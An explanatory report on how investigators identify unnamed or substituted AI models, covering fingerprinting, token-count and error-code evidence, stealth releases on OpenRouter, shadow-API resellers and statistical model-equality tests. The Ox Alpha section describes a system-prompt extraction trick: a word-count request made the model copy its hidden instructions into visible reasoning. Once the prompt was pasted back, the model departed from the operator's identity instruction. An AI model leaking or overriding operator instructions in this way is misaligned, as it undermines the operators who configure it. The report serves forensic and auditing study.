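# Identifying unnamed AI models in international competition: developer, origin and capabilities

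## What it means to know which model is answering

Identifying an AI model means finding out which model produced an online service's answers, where that model comes from, who runs it and what it can do. The need arises in ordinary office work, for example when a trade ministry official asks an online service about export figures and gets a competent answer under a model name that no one at the ministry has heard before. The official can judge the answer, but the machine that produced it may be in another country, and the name is a label somebody chose, which may not identify the model.

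A language model behaves as it does because of its *weights*, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Two systems with the same weights are the same model, even if their owners give them different names. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. The *operator* is whoever runs it and directs its use, and may have no link to the developer. The official's question went to an *endpoint*, a network address where users can get answers from a model but can't see its weights.

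### Four questions in one

"Which model is this?" combines four questions: which weights are running, who developed them, who operates them, and what the system can do. Answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Suppose the official establishes that the weights are those of Gemma 4, a Google model. Gemma 4 is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The official then knows the developer, but the operator could still be a start-up or a foreign intelligence service. If the official instead has an invoice with a company's address on it, the operator is known, but the company may well decline to say whose model it sells. Or the ministry sets the system two hundred programming problems overnight and it solves nearly all of them. The ministry then knows a fair amount about the system's capability, but still can't name the model, its developer or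 its operator. The weights can be uncertain even when the developer is known. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested an endpoint that the French company Mistral runs itself and could not determine which of two Mistral releases it was serving.

Knowing a model's weights is not enough to establish its capability either, because the operator's settings also matter. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), a method for tracing where models come from, distinguishes the underlying model from the instance, which is the model together with the configuration users reach it through. One such setting is whether the model works through a problem at length before answering, called reasoning. Parikh found an endpoint, sold as Kimi K2.5, whose answers matched the older Kimi K2. Other Kimi K2.5 endpoints also matched Kimi K2 when reasoning was switched off, so the answers alone could not distinguish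 the new model with reasoning off from the old model under a new name. A test score therefore describes the instance tested, and the same weights may do better in another configuration.

### Between the question and the answer

A request often passes through more companies than the user realises. A *routing service* passes each request to one of many models, or to one of several companies that host the same model. On OpenRouter, a widely used routing service, the price of a single open-weight model can differ thirtyfold between hosts. In October 2026 Parikh sent ten ordinary requests for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick through OpenRouter. Judging by the bills, four of the ten went to a host that was serving Google's Gemma 4 under Maverick's name. The host replied that it served Meta's official release, but it did not address the billing evidence.

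The operator can also place a *system prompt*, a set of instructions, before the user's text. It can tell the model what name to give, so the unfamiliar name in the ministry may come from there. Users can sometimes detect such text from their bills, because sellers charge by the token, a unit of text that is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For the question "What is today's date?", Parikh's bill was 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Model families use different *tokenizers*, the components that split text into tokens, but these differences are far too small to explain that gap. Somebody had added more than a thousand tokens of text, and since the request went through OpenRouter, the bill could not show whether it was OpenRouter or Grok's developer.

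### What an investigator can get at

A *black-box test* uses only a model's answers and any other data the endpoint returns; a *white-box test* inspects the weights or internal computations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) orders kinds of access by how close each brings an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch. That order is useful for identifying the model but not its operator, because rebuilding a system doesn't reveal who rents the machine it runs on. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts information about a system's development and deployment in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. For an unnamed model, the practical order from least access to most is text, endpoint data, token probabilities, the provider's account records, the weights, and the hardware.

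When text is the only evidence, asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. *Just Ask* (2026) asked 41 models, and 11 of them named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA* (an unrelated project with the same name), approached 16 models indirectly, through riddles and stories, and the share of conversations in which a model claimed a false identity outright ranged from 0% to 82%. Some models do better when asked directly. Four reasoning models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, though none ever gave its exact name. The errors probably occur because training data contains a great deal of text from other companies' models. If so, a wrong name is a hint about the training data but a poor guide to the weights.

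A model's habits of wording are better evidence of its identity than its name. When asked to name a smell, for example, one model keeps answering "petrichor" while most answer "lavender". A measurable pattern like this is called a *fingerprint*. Using forty one-word questions, Parikh identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% accuracy among 51 models from a single answer, a list of 294 numbers. Both figures depend on the right model being among the candidates. Parikh's method mistakes a model it has no record of for that model's nearest relative, which may happen when the name is unfamiliar. Answers also allow a direct test of capability, but only of what the system did when asked, and they reveal almost nothing about who operates it.

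Endpoint data means the by-products of a request, such as token counts and error messages. In the Maverick case, the suspect host billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages. Other hosts of Gemma 4 billed the same numbers, while other hosts of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. This strongly supports a claim that already had text evidence behind it. Token counts are much weaker evidence that one model descends from another. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) set a threshold that perfectly separated 12 pairs of endpoints into same family and different family, then tried it on 12 new pairs. Only six of those returned enough usable data, and the test missed two of the four same-family pairs among them. In Chen's reading, matching counts show a shared tokenizer and a shared way of wrapping requests. Chen also logged 189 error responses, which came from causes such as account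 limits, and 157 successful answers with no token count, and treated neither as a sign that two models differ. A dishonest reseller could also rewrite the counts.

Some endpoints return token probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, but the text shows only the token chosen. The probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were, so each request reveals more about the model's weights. Investigators often can't get these probabilities; Zhang and colleagues assume access to them for the model they start from, but only to plain text from the suspect model. The probabilities also vary between identical requests because server load slightly alters the arithmetic, so tests of identity have to be statistical. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B, set always to take its most probable token, gave 80 different completions in 1,000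 runs.

A provider's account records cover who opened the account, how they paid, where the requests came from and, if the provider kept logs, what they asked. For a hosted model, these records are normally the best way to identify the operator, though the account may be under a false name. They don't help if the operator downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on private machines. Each company's records also cover only its own systems. OpenRouter searched its records, matched Parikh's requests to the disputed host and reproduced the token counts. This confirmed where the requests had gone, but OpenRouter's records couldn't show which model the host had loaded.

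An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them number by number, and an exact match shows that they are the same. The investigator can also test a model's capabilities at leisure, including what it does after further training. But weights contain no record of who has run them, and having the file does not prove that a given endpoint was using it at a particular time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) stress in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a provider may replace a model between an incident and the inquiry, so that an outside investigator unknowingly examines the wrong one.

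Only the hardware can close that gap, because the chips hold the weights in memory while the model runs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank this memory as the most perishable evidence. New requests overwrite it, and recovering it usually depends on monitoring installed beforehand. The proposed remedy is attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about what it is running. They also point out that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often the hardest for the first victim to reach. The ministry is in that position, with only some text and perhaps a token count.

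### When a copy is still the same model

Even if a model is defined by its weights, whether two models are the same can be hard to answer with a simple yes or no, because people often alter weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them.

A new model usually starts from a *base model*, an existing model that someone changes by *further training*, which means continuing its training on new material. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation of a large public site for sharing models, uses the term "base model" more loosely and gives four labels for how one model descends from another. A "quantized" copy stores each number less precisely, which saves memory and usually changes the answers little. A "finetune" is a further-trained copy whose weights have all changed somewhat and whose skills or manners may have changed a lot.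 An "adapter" adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A "merge" combines two or more models. The site infers the label and the uploader can overrule it, so the label could be wrong.

*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another without access to the other's weights, is harder to classify. The new model can pick up the original's style, and perhaps its name, but it has none of the original's weights, so by that test it is a different model. Researchers who trace *provenance*, meaning a model's developer and the earlier models it derives from, nevertheless tend to count distilled variants as part of the original model's family, as Zhang and colleagues do.

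Zhang and colleagues put 40 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions to Qwen-2.5-7B and compared its answers with those of two other models. A further-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B chose the same option on 32 questions, and Qwen3-1.7B, which they class as unrelated, did so on 21. Capable models often agree, even when unrelated, because both answer correctly. On questions selected because Qwen-2.5-7B gave a firm and unusual wrong answer, the figures were 39 and 10. Their finished method identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, but they warn against using it as the sole basis for attributing a model to anyone.

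White-box access reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a thief can reorder a model's internal units so that the file looks different but the model computes the same answers. Pruning, which cuts parts out of a model, hides its origin more effectively. After such pruning, one direct comparison of weights found almost no similarity between Llama-2-7b and its descendants. Comparing internal activity can instead make unrelated models look related. Seven models with no common descent scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, on a scale where an earlier method treated 0.5 as the mark of a relative. The paper's own method, which tracks how internal activity changes from layer to layer, classified every pair correctly in a trial of 56 models, but it requires access to the suspect model's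 internals, which the user of an endpoint doesn't have.

Because models can be similar to different degrees, it can also be unclear who developed one. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. Parikh found that its nearest neighbour among 94 models was Qwen3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Qwen3's nearest neighbour was Palmyra X5. This shows that the two models answer alike, but Parikh does not claim that one was derived from the other. If one was, both companies could fairly be called developers of the derived model, and a buyer who cared about the country of origin would need to know about both.

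Governments care about a model's identity because they have to assign blame for attacks, enforce rules that depend on where a model comes from, and estimate how strong other countries' models are. Assigning blame requires knowing who operated the model, while enforcing the rules mostly requires knowing its developer and base model. Estimating strength requires knowing what the system can do and who developed those capabilities.

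## Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha: anonymous Chinese models on a public platform

A *stealth model* is a model that a platform offers to the public without naming its developer. The routing service OpenRouter has carried a series of them, usually free and under codenames ending in "Alpha". They are a good test of identification methods because the developer normally comes forward within days or weeks, and anyone can then check the guesses. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counted 20 stealth releases by nine developers in 2025 and 2026, one of which had gone unclaimed for more than eight months.

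American companies also test models anonymously. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as Quasar Alpha in 2025, and Ifeng's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article by the Chinese magazine GeekPark, also names xAI and NVIDIA. Chinese companies took up the practice in earnest in 2026. In February, Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, offered an early version of its GLM-5 as Pony Alpha. Within two days, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) set out to compare the model's tokenizer with those of likely candidates, and Zhipu acknowledged the model as its own five days after launch. In April, Ant Group tested Ling-2.6-flash as Elephant Alpha, and Alibaba's HappyHorse reached the top of a public ranking of video models before Alibaba acknowledged making it.

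Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, says the platform and the developers want to see how people use and rate a model when they don't know who made it. People give a model with a famous name second chances and avoid trying one with an unpopular name. Z.ai also said its purpose was to collect feedback, according to NDTV Profit. Ifeng adds commercial motives. Many foreign programmers have heard of Chinese models but never used one, and they will try a mysterious free model when a company announcement might not persuade them to. The usage data then help the developer set a price and choose its customers.

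### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March 2026, and many developers took it for V4, the Chinese company DeepSeek's next large model. The guess drew attention well beyond programmers because DeepSeek's earlier low-cost models had set off a worldwide fall in technology shares in 2025.

Baptista (2026) reported the clues for Reuters on 18 March in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*. The model's profile page gave its size as one trillion parameters (another word for weights) and its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, as up to a million tokens. Chinese media expected much the same of V4. In Reuters' tests, the chatbot called itself Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, as DeepSeek's chatbot does. When asked who had made it, it answered, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length."

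Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds AI agents, was struck by the combination of a million-token window, reasoning and free access. Daniel Dewhurst, another engineer, leaned towards DeepSeek as the developer. He considered the model's way of reasoning the strongest signal because it reflects training and is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He found that Hunter Alpha handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems and seemed to have a different architecture, and concluded that it was "likely not DeepSeek V4".

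Ozkul was right. On the day of the Reuters report, Xiaomi, the phone and electric car maker, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro model.

Most of the clues could not have separated DeepSeek from its competitors. The size and context window matched press rumours about a model that few people outside DeepSeek could have seen. Any company could have stopped collecting training text in May 2025, and that date came from the chatbot, which is an unreliable source of information about itself. Dewhurst's clue was better, but a style of reasoning can spread between companies when staff move or when one model is trained on another's outputs. The Standard of Hong Kong reported that Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's team, had worked on DeepSeek's R1, which may explain some of the resemblance. Ozkul's method was better because he compared Hunter Alpha with existing DeepSeek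 models. But DeepSeek could have changed its tokenizer for V4, so his evidence was weaker than the outcome makes it look, and it did not point to Xiaomi.

### Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026. It was free, accepted text, images and video, and had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. People could also use it through OpenCode, a coding agent, which promised near-unlimited use for a week and advertised that the provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. On 26 August Z.ai confirmed to Bloomberg that the model was its GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026).

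Investigators had more evidence than in March. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a post by the search-marketing firm DEJAN, describes how the firm obtained the system prompt. DEJAN asked the model how many words the previous message contained. The only previous message was the system prompt, which the model copied into its visible reasoning to count the words. The prompt told the model to identify itself strictly as "ox-alpha", "developed by an undisclosed organization", and as no other model. When DEJAN pasted this text back as an ordinary message, the model refused to adopt what it called a false identity and said it was GLM, made by Z.ai.

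The answer was correct, but it was weak evidence. By Xi's count, users had tried about 300 times to trick Ox Alpha into naming its maker without one credible success, and copies of GLM models on private machines had called themselves Claude. DEJAN also compressed Ox Alpha's writing together with samples from known models. Two texts that share phrasing take up less space when compressed together than two that don't, and this comparison pointed to GLM as well.

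*免费、强大！神秘模型“牛来”引发网络热议*, by Long Yue (龙玥), reports stronger evidence from a start-up founder and former Baidu and Alibaba executive known online as lizikk_zhu. Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 produced matching token counts for 25 awkward strings containing Chinese characters, emoji and Cyrillic letters. Ox Alpha and Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo also used the same number of tokens on each of a set of test videos: 296, 296, 884 and 1,064. Video token counts depend on how many frames a system samples and how it adjusts for length and resolution, so a match means that several separate design choices agree. An invalid request to Ox Alpha returned error code 1210, which lizikk_zhu believed only Z.ai used, and an unreadable image produced an error message in Chinese. The model also gave the Chinese government's line on politically sensitive questions, though this fits almost any Chinese developer.

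From this evidence, lizikk_zhu concluded with 70–80% confidence that Ox Alpha was an unreleased GLM-5.3 with vision, or perhaps GLM-5.5. lizikk_zhu put the odds that the video counts matched by coincidence at about zero, but they would also match if another company was running Z.ai's model or if Z.ai had shared its video software with a partner. lizikk_zhu was right about the developer and close on the version, but did not identify Ox Alpha as the cheap model in the line, for which Z.ai soon charged a twentieth of the price of GLM-5.3.

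### Why token counts supported both GLM and Microsoft

By the weekend after the launch, opinion had moved away from Z.ai. Long cites the analyst Andrew Curran, who observed that GLM was still the favourite on Friday evening but that confidence had faded by Saturday morning. Some people suspected Google, because several of its employees had begun posting vague hints. A more serious theory was that Ox Alpha came from Microsoft's MAI family. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, repeated a report by the technology site Wccftech that the model used cl100k_base, a tokenizer made by OpenAI, and treated this as evidence against a Chinese origin. According to tbreak, the researcher Robert Lukoszko also matched the tokenizer to Microsoft's models and ruled out the leading Chinese labs.

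The Microsoft theory and the correct one both relied on tokenizers. But a developer can build its tokenizer on a vocabulary that another company has published, and the two tokenizers will then split many test strings, especially English ones, in the same way. A resemblance to Microsoft's tokenizer was therefore far too little evidence for Lukoszko to rule out every Chinese lab.

Xi's study shows how to reduce the risk. Because bills also count any hidden system prompt, the difference between two endpoints' bills for the same text has two parts:

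difference = (text tokens at A − text tokens at B) + (hidden tokens at A − hidden tokens at B)

If both endpoints use the same tokenizer, the first bracket is zero for every text. The second stays the same as long as neither operator changes the hidden prompt. So the total should be one fixed number, however long the text is. With different tokenizers it should drift as the texts get longer and more varied. Xi's measurements of 23 August, three days before Z.ai came forward, gave these differences in tokens:

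| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Short prompts | All prompts, including long ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

Three unrelated models appeared related when compared on short prompts alone, but the long texts ruled them out. The constant 75 also fits DEJAN's finding, since the system prompt it extracted was 56 words long, which would come to roughly 75 tokens.

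GLM-5.2 also passed the test, because it shares a tokenizer with GLM-5.3. To choose between the versions, Xi turned to OpenRouter's catalogue, where only 6 of 422 models had the same context window and maximum answer length as Ox Alpha. This correctly pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, although Xi had not predicted the Flash variant. Xi's own dated logs are the evidence that Xi reached this view before the announcement, and Xi concedes that a prediction published beforehand would be stronger evidence. Catalogue entries can also mislead. OpenAI's Polaris Alpha was listed anonymously with a context window of 262,144 tokens, but it turned out to be GPT-5.1, which has a context window of 400,000.

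### What an error message identifies

Error code 1210 is evidence about whose serving software handled the request, and only indirectly about which model was behind it. Z.ai's documentation page *Errors* lists 1210 as the code for an invalid parameter in the request. A server normally checks a request before passing anything to the model, and rejects a faulty one with a message that a programmer wrote in advance. If Z.ai had hosted another developer's model, a faulty request would probably still have returned 1210. If Tencent had hosted GLM on its own software, the error would have been Tencent's, but the token counts would still have matched GLM.

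Long reports that several analysts doubted that Z.ai had the computing power to supply 100 trillion tokens a day for a week. Some suggested another version of the Z.ai theory, in which the weights were Z.ai's but the servers were Xiaomi's or Tencent's. The token evidence could not settle this. The error code was evidence against it, because requests seemed to be reaching Z.ai's own software, although that software could have been running on rented machines.

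The doubters had also started from an advertised capacity rather than actual traffic. The total reported in Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) works out to an average of about 4 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, though people were also using the model through OpenCode.

A careful operator can remove such traces. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenRouter prepared to test an unreleased OpenAI model. Its staff had about a day to disguise the format of error messages and change the message identifiers, which begin with "chatcmpl-" for OpenAI models. Expert users still recognised the model from its tokenizer and the way it formatted tool calls. OpenRouter had expected this and only wanted to keep the secret for a two-week trial. Chen points out that token counts can be tampered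 with too. So a missing error code means little, and a forger could plant a false one. The case for Z.ai was strong because someone would have had to fake several kinds of trace at once, and nobody had an obvious reason to do so.

Users have also tried to identify later stealth releases, sometimes on thinner evidence. Union Alpha appeared on 16 September 2026. Wallstreetcn's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reports that some users suspected OpenAI because the model's style resembled GPT's, while others compared its results with those of GLM-5.3-Flash and suspected Z.ai. One tester, Mike Gannotti, ran 157 tests but declined to name a developer and dismissed the community's fingerprinting as rumour. OpenRouter's *Stealth* list identifies Space Bunny Alpha as MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. The same list includes Union Alpha and shows that Crouton Alpha had processed 1.04 trillion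 tokens and still had no named developer.

### Sending code to an unknown company

Ox Alpha's makers intended it for programming, so users sent it source code, and for six days they did not know who was receiving it. They also had conflicting accounts of what would happen to their code. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) listing, the provider retained prompts and answers but did not use them for training. OpenCode promised "zero data retention". Politis, a Cypriot newspaper, reported that OpenRouter's general terms for stealth models allowed wider use than its listing did. Hunter Alpha's listing had stated plainly that the provider logged everything and might use it to improve the model.

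OpenRouter and OpenCode may each have been right about their own arrangement with Z.ai, but users could not check. The difference matters because a company that keeps prompts can lose them to a thief or hand them to a government, even if it promises not to train on them. While people were still guessing what the model was, Constantin (2026) argued in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that knowing the terms was more useful than knowing the identity. That is probably right for someone pasting in a hobby project, but not for a company with trade secrets, because the worth of a promise depends on who made it and which courts can enforce it.

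The critics' main reply to the developers is that the test is unequal. According to Ifeng's article, the developer and the platform know whose model it is, where it runs and what they are recording, while the user has only a codename and a short notice. Corporate users complained that a stealth model could disappear before their compliance department finished reviewing it. The critics do not dispute that blind trials give fairer ratings. But a developer could hide its name and still publish one binding data policy and the country where its servers are, although naming the country would reveal something about the developer's identity.

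A named provider may still break its promises about data. Between July and November 2026 the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts through OpenRouter, each containing a unique link or fake credential. Any use of a planted item proved that someone had read that prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that Dragos caught outsiders using these items, including some from requests marked for zero retention. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports a different failure at one host, Novita, which admitted that for more than five months it had misdirected some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own servers. Those users knew which model and host they had chosen but were wrong about who was receiving their text. These findings do not concern Ox Alpha, but they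 show that outsiders can test a retention promise, although this method would miss prompts that are stored but never used.

### National standing and a ten-question test

Euronews published *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026) on 25 August, when no developer had claimed Ox Alpha and Microsoft was still a candidate. The guess that the model was Chinese was correct, but if Microsoft had built it, the same model would have been evidence of an American lead.

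The claim that Ox Alpha was very powerful rested on little evidence. Ox Alpha passed eight of the ten tasks that a programmer ran from DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Long compares this 80% with 65% for Claude Fable and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single run of ten pass-or-fail tasks cannot produce 65% or 52%, so those figures probably come from larger or repeated trials. Eight passes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%. Long counts a second tester's result as confirmation, but that tester recorded four passes, four near-passes and two failures, which is 80% only if near-passes count as passes. A larger community retest gave about 63%, according to Ifeng. On INDUCTION, a test of abstract reasoning, Ox Alpha scored below DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the tester needed 551 requests to get 87 usable answers. He could not tell whether the failures came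 from the model or from OpenRouter's connection to it. Ox Alpha was clearly capable, but these tests could not establish its rank among models, let alone rank countries.

Usage figures had a similar effect, and they vary by source. Yicai Global reports 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the seven days to 25 August, twice the total of the next model. All About Industries, citing Chinese financial media, puts the figure above 50 trillion after five days, and Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump* puts it above 62 trillion before release. The higher totals may include OpenCode, but neither account makes clear whether they do. Yicai Global notes that token counts do not measure users, completed tasks or income. Token counts are also a poor measure of demand when the tokens are free. Z.ai's shares nevertheless closed more than 12% higher in the session after the announcement, according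 to News Anyway.

### The claim about Chinese chips

The share price may have risen as much because of Z.ai's claim, in the same announcement, that all of Ox Alpha's traffic had run on Chinese-made chips at a cost per token comparable to that of Nvidia's processors. If the claim is true, US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China did not stop a Chinese company from serving a popular model worldwide.

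The claim comes from Z.ai itself, and Yicai Global notes that the company did not disclose which chips it used. Press reports put the total at about 100,000 chips. When users asked about the hardware on the model's Hugging Face page, one of them could find only a newspaper's figure. The claim also covers only the chips that answered requests during the test, not those used to train the model.

The claim is arithmetically plausible. If 100,000 chips handled 23.2 trillion tokens in six days, each processed about 450 tokens a second. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion weights per token, and each of those weights needs about two arithmetic operations, so each chip would have done about 16 trillion operations a second. That is a small fraction of what a modern AI chip can do, even after allowing for traffic from OpenCode and the limited memory speed of the Chinese chips. But a much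 smaller cluster, or one that included Nvidia processors, could have done the same work.

Users of an endpoint cannot collect the evidence needed to check the claim. Z.ai would first have to name the chips and the data centres. Because the weights are public, an outside laboratory could then run the model on the same type of chip and measure its speed and cost. That would show that the chips could have served the model in August, but not that they did. To establish that, an auditor would need to compare Z.ai's server logs and its purchase and power records with OpenRouter's record of the traffic. OpenRouter's record could confirm how many requests Z.ai answered, but not which hardware it used. Attestation could tie individual answers to particular chips if the auditor trusted the chip maker holding the signing keys, but the machines have to sign at the time they answer. Without signatures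 from August, an audit of that test would have to rely mostly on Z.ai's own records. In a future test, inspectors could visit the data centres while traffic was running and switch off part of the cluster to see whether the service slowed down.

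## Testing whether a seller serves the model it advertises

Users of Ox Alpha knew that its developer was withholding its name, but a reseller's customers are given a model name, usually a famous one, and must decide whether to believe it. *Model substitution* means serving a different model, or an altered copy, under the advertised name. A seller can profit from this by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. The host that served Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick did it on OpenRouter, which keeps records of where it sends requests, but many resellers publish nothing about where their answers come from.

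### Shadow APIs

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and in the AI industry the term usually means paid access to a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *shadow API* for a service that resells a well-known model in places where the developer does not offer it, without documenting how it gets access. The customer has a key from the reseller instead of an account with OpenAI or Google. OpenRouter is not a shadow API under this definition because it discloses how it routes requests.

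OpenAI does not offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. A researcher in Shanghai therefore has no official way to buy access to GPT-5. Other customers find the official price too high or have no payment method the developer accepts.

To find out how many researchers rely on these services, the team started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. It found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of them used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs and followed up on the results until it found nothing new. It identified 17 services that researchers had used in 187 papers. Fifteen of the 17 belonged to individuals who did not disclose their identities, and four had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

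Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the more popular services, labelled A, E and H, on eight models each, or 24 endpoints in all. It used LLMmap, a published fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model whose answers are closest. At 11 endpoints (45.8%) the closest model was not the advertised one. Three more endpoints matched the right model, but only loosely. These were the 11 failures:

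| Advertised model | Closest known model | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |

Only four of the 11 matched another developer's model. The two DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints seem to have been downgraded from a model that reasons at length to one that does not. But in the last two rows, the customer apparently received a more expensive model than the one advertised, which a dishonest seller has no obvious reason to supply. LLMmap probably misidentified one model as another from the same developer, in which case the true rate of substitution was lower than 45.8%.

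LLMmap's match of two supposed GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B is doubtful for a different reason. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, scores 3% on those problems, so GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have produced the endpoints' scores. But a statistical comparison found that their answers differed from official GPT-5's, so the service probably wasn't serving GPT-5 as advertised. It may have been running a capable model that LLMmap had no record of, or sending only some requests to GPT-5.

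An endpoint could also match the advertised model's fingerprint and still perform much worse. All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints did so, answering about 37% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly, against 84% for Google's own endpoint. On a question about a patient in labour with heavy bleeding who asks for a transfer to another hospital, Google's endpoint answered correctly in all three runs, while the services' endpoints gave the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. That would be consistent with the fingerprint, but it should also have lowered mathematics scores, and the statistical comparison showed no difference in those. The three services scored so similarly that they may share a supplier, though the audit could not establish this.

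An ordinary quality check would not always reveal a swap either. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9% and the official GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%, so a customer who tested service H on GPQA alone would have had no reason to suspect a swap.

The consequences are worst for people who publish measurements of a named model. Under one attack designed to make models answer harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the three shadow versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who bought access to any of the shadow versions would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

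### Comparing a seller with a trusted copy

The most direct test compares the seller's model with a copy of the advertised model that the tester trusts, either weights from the developer or the developer's own endpoint. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a formal statistical test.

The tester first sends each prompt several times to both the trusted copy and the seller, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In most of their trials, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten answers per prompt.

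The tester then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are:

distance = (average similarity within the trusted copy's answers) + (average similarity within the seller's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

For long answers, similarity can be the number of positions at which two texts have the same character. For one-word answers, it can be 1 if the words are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prompt asks for a random number, and the trusted copy answers 42 in 80% of cases and 37 in the rest, while the seller's endpoint gives each number half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the seller, and also 0.5 for one answer from each source. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

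Even two copies of the same model will show some distance, because the tester has only a sample of answers from each. The tester uses *permutation* to find how much distance chance alone can produce. The tester pools all the answers to a prompt, deals them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance. If the same model wrote all the answers, the original grouping is like any other random deal. After a thousand deals, the tester sets the threshold at the distance that only 5% of them exceed, and a seller whose distance is above it fails.

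With about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered copies of a model, such as those with less precise weights or a hidden statistical mark in their text. It detected every swap for an unrelated model but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all advertised as serving one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The models are now old, and the results don't show what the same companies serve today, but they did show that a customer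 could check an endpoint for less than a dollar.

### When honest sellers fail

The permutation threshold limits false alarms to 5% only if an honest seller's answers follow exactly the same distribution as the trusted copy's. A seller who adds a system prompt breaks that condition, even if the weights are unchanged. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on five open-weight models, testing each with three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service script of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 trials, and the single space was enough to cause this error for three of the five models. *AgentProv* also checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the official format for wrapping a request, some of them because of hidden system prompts.

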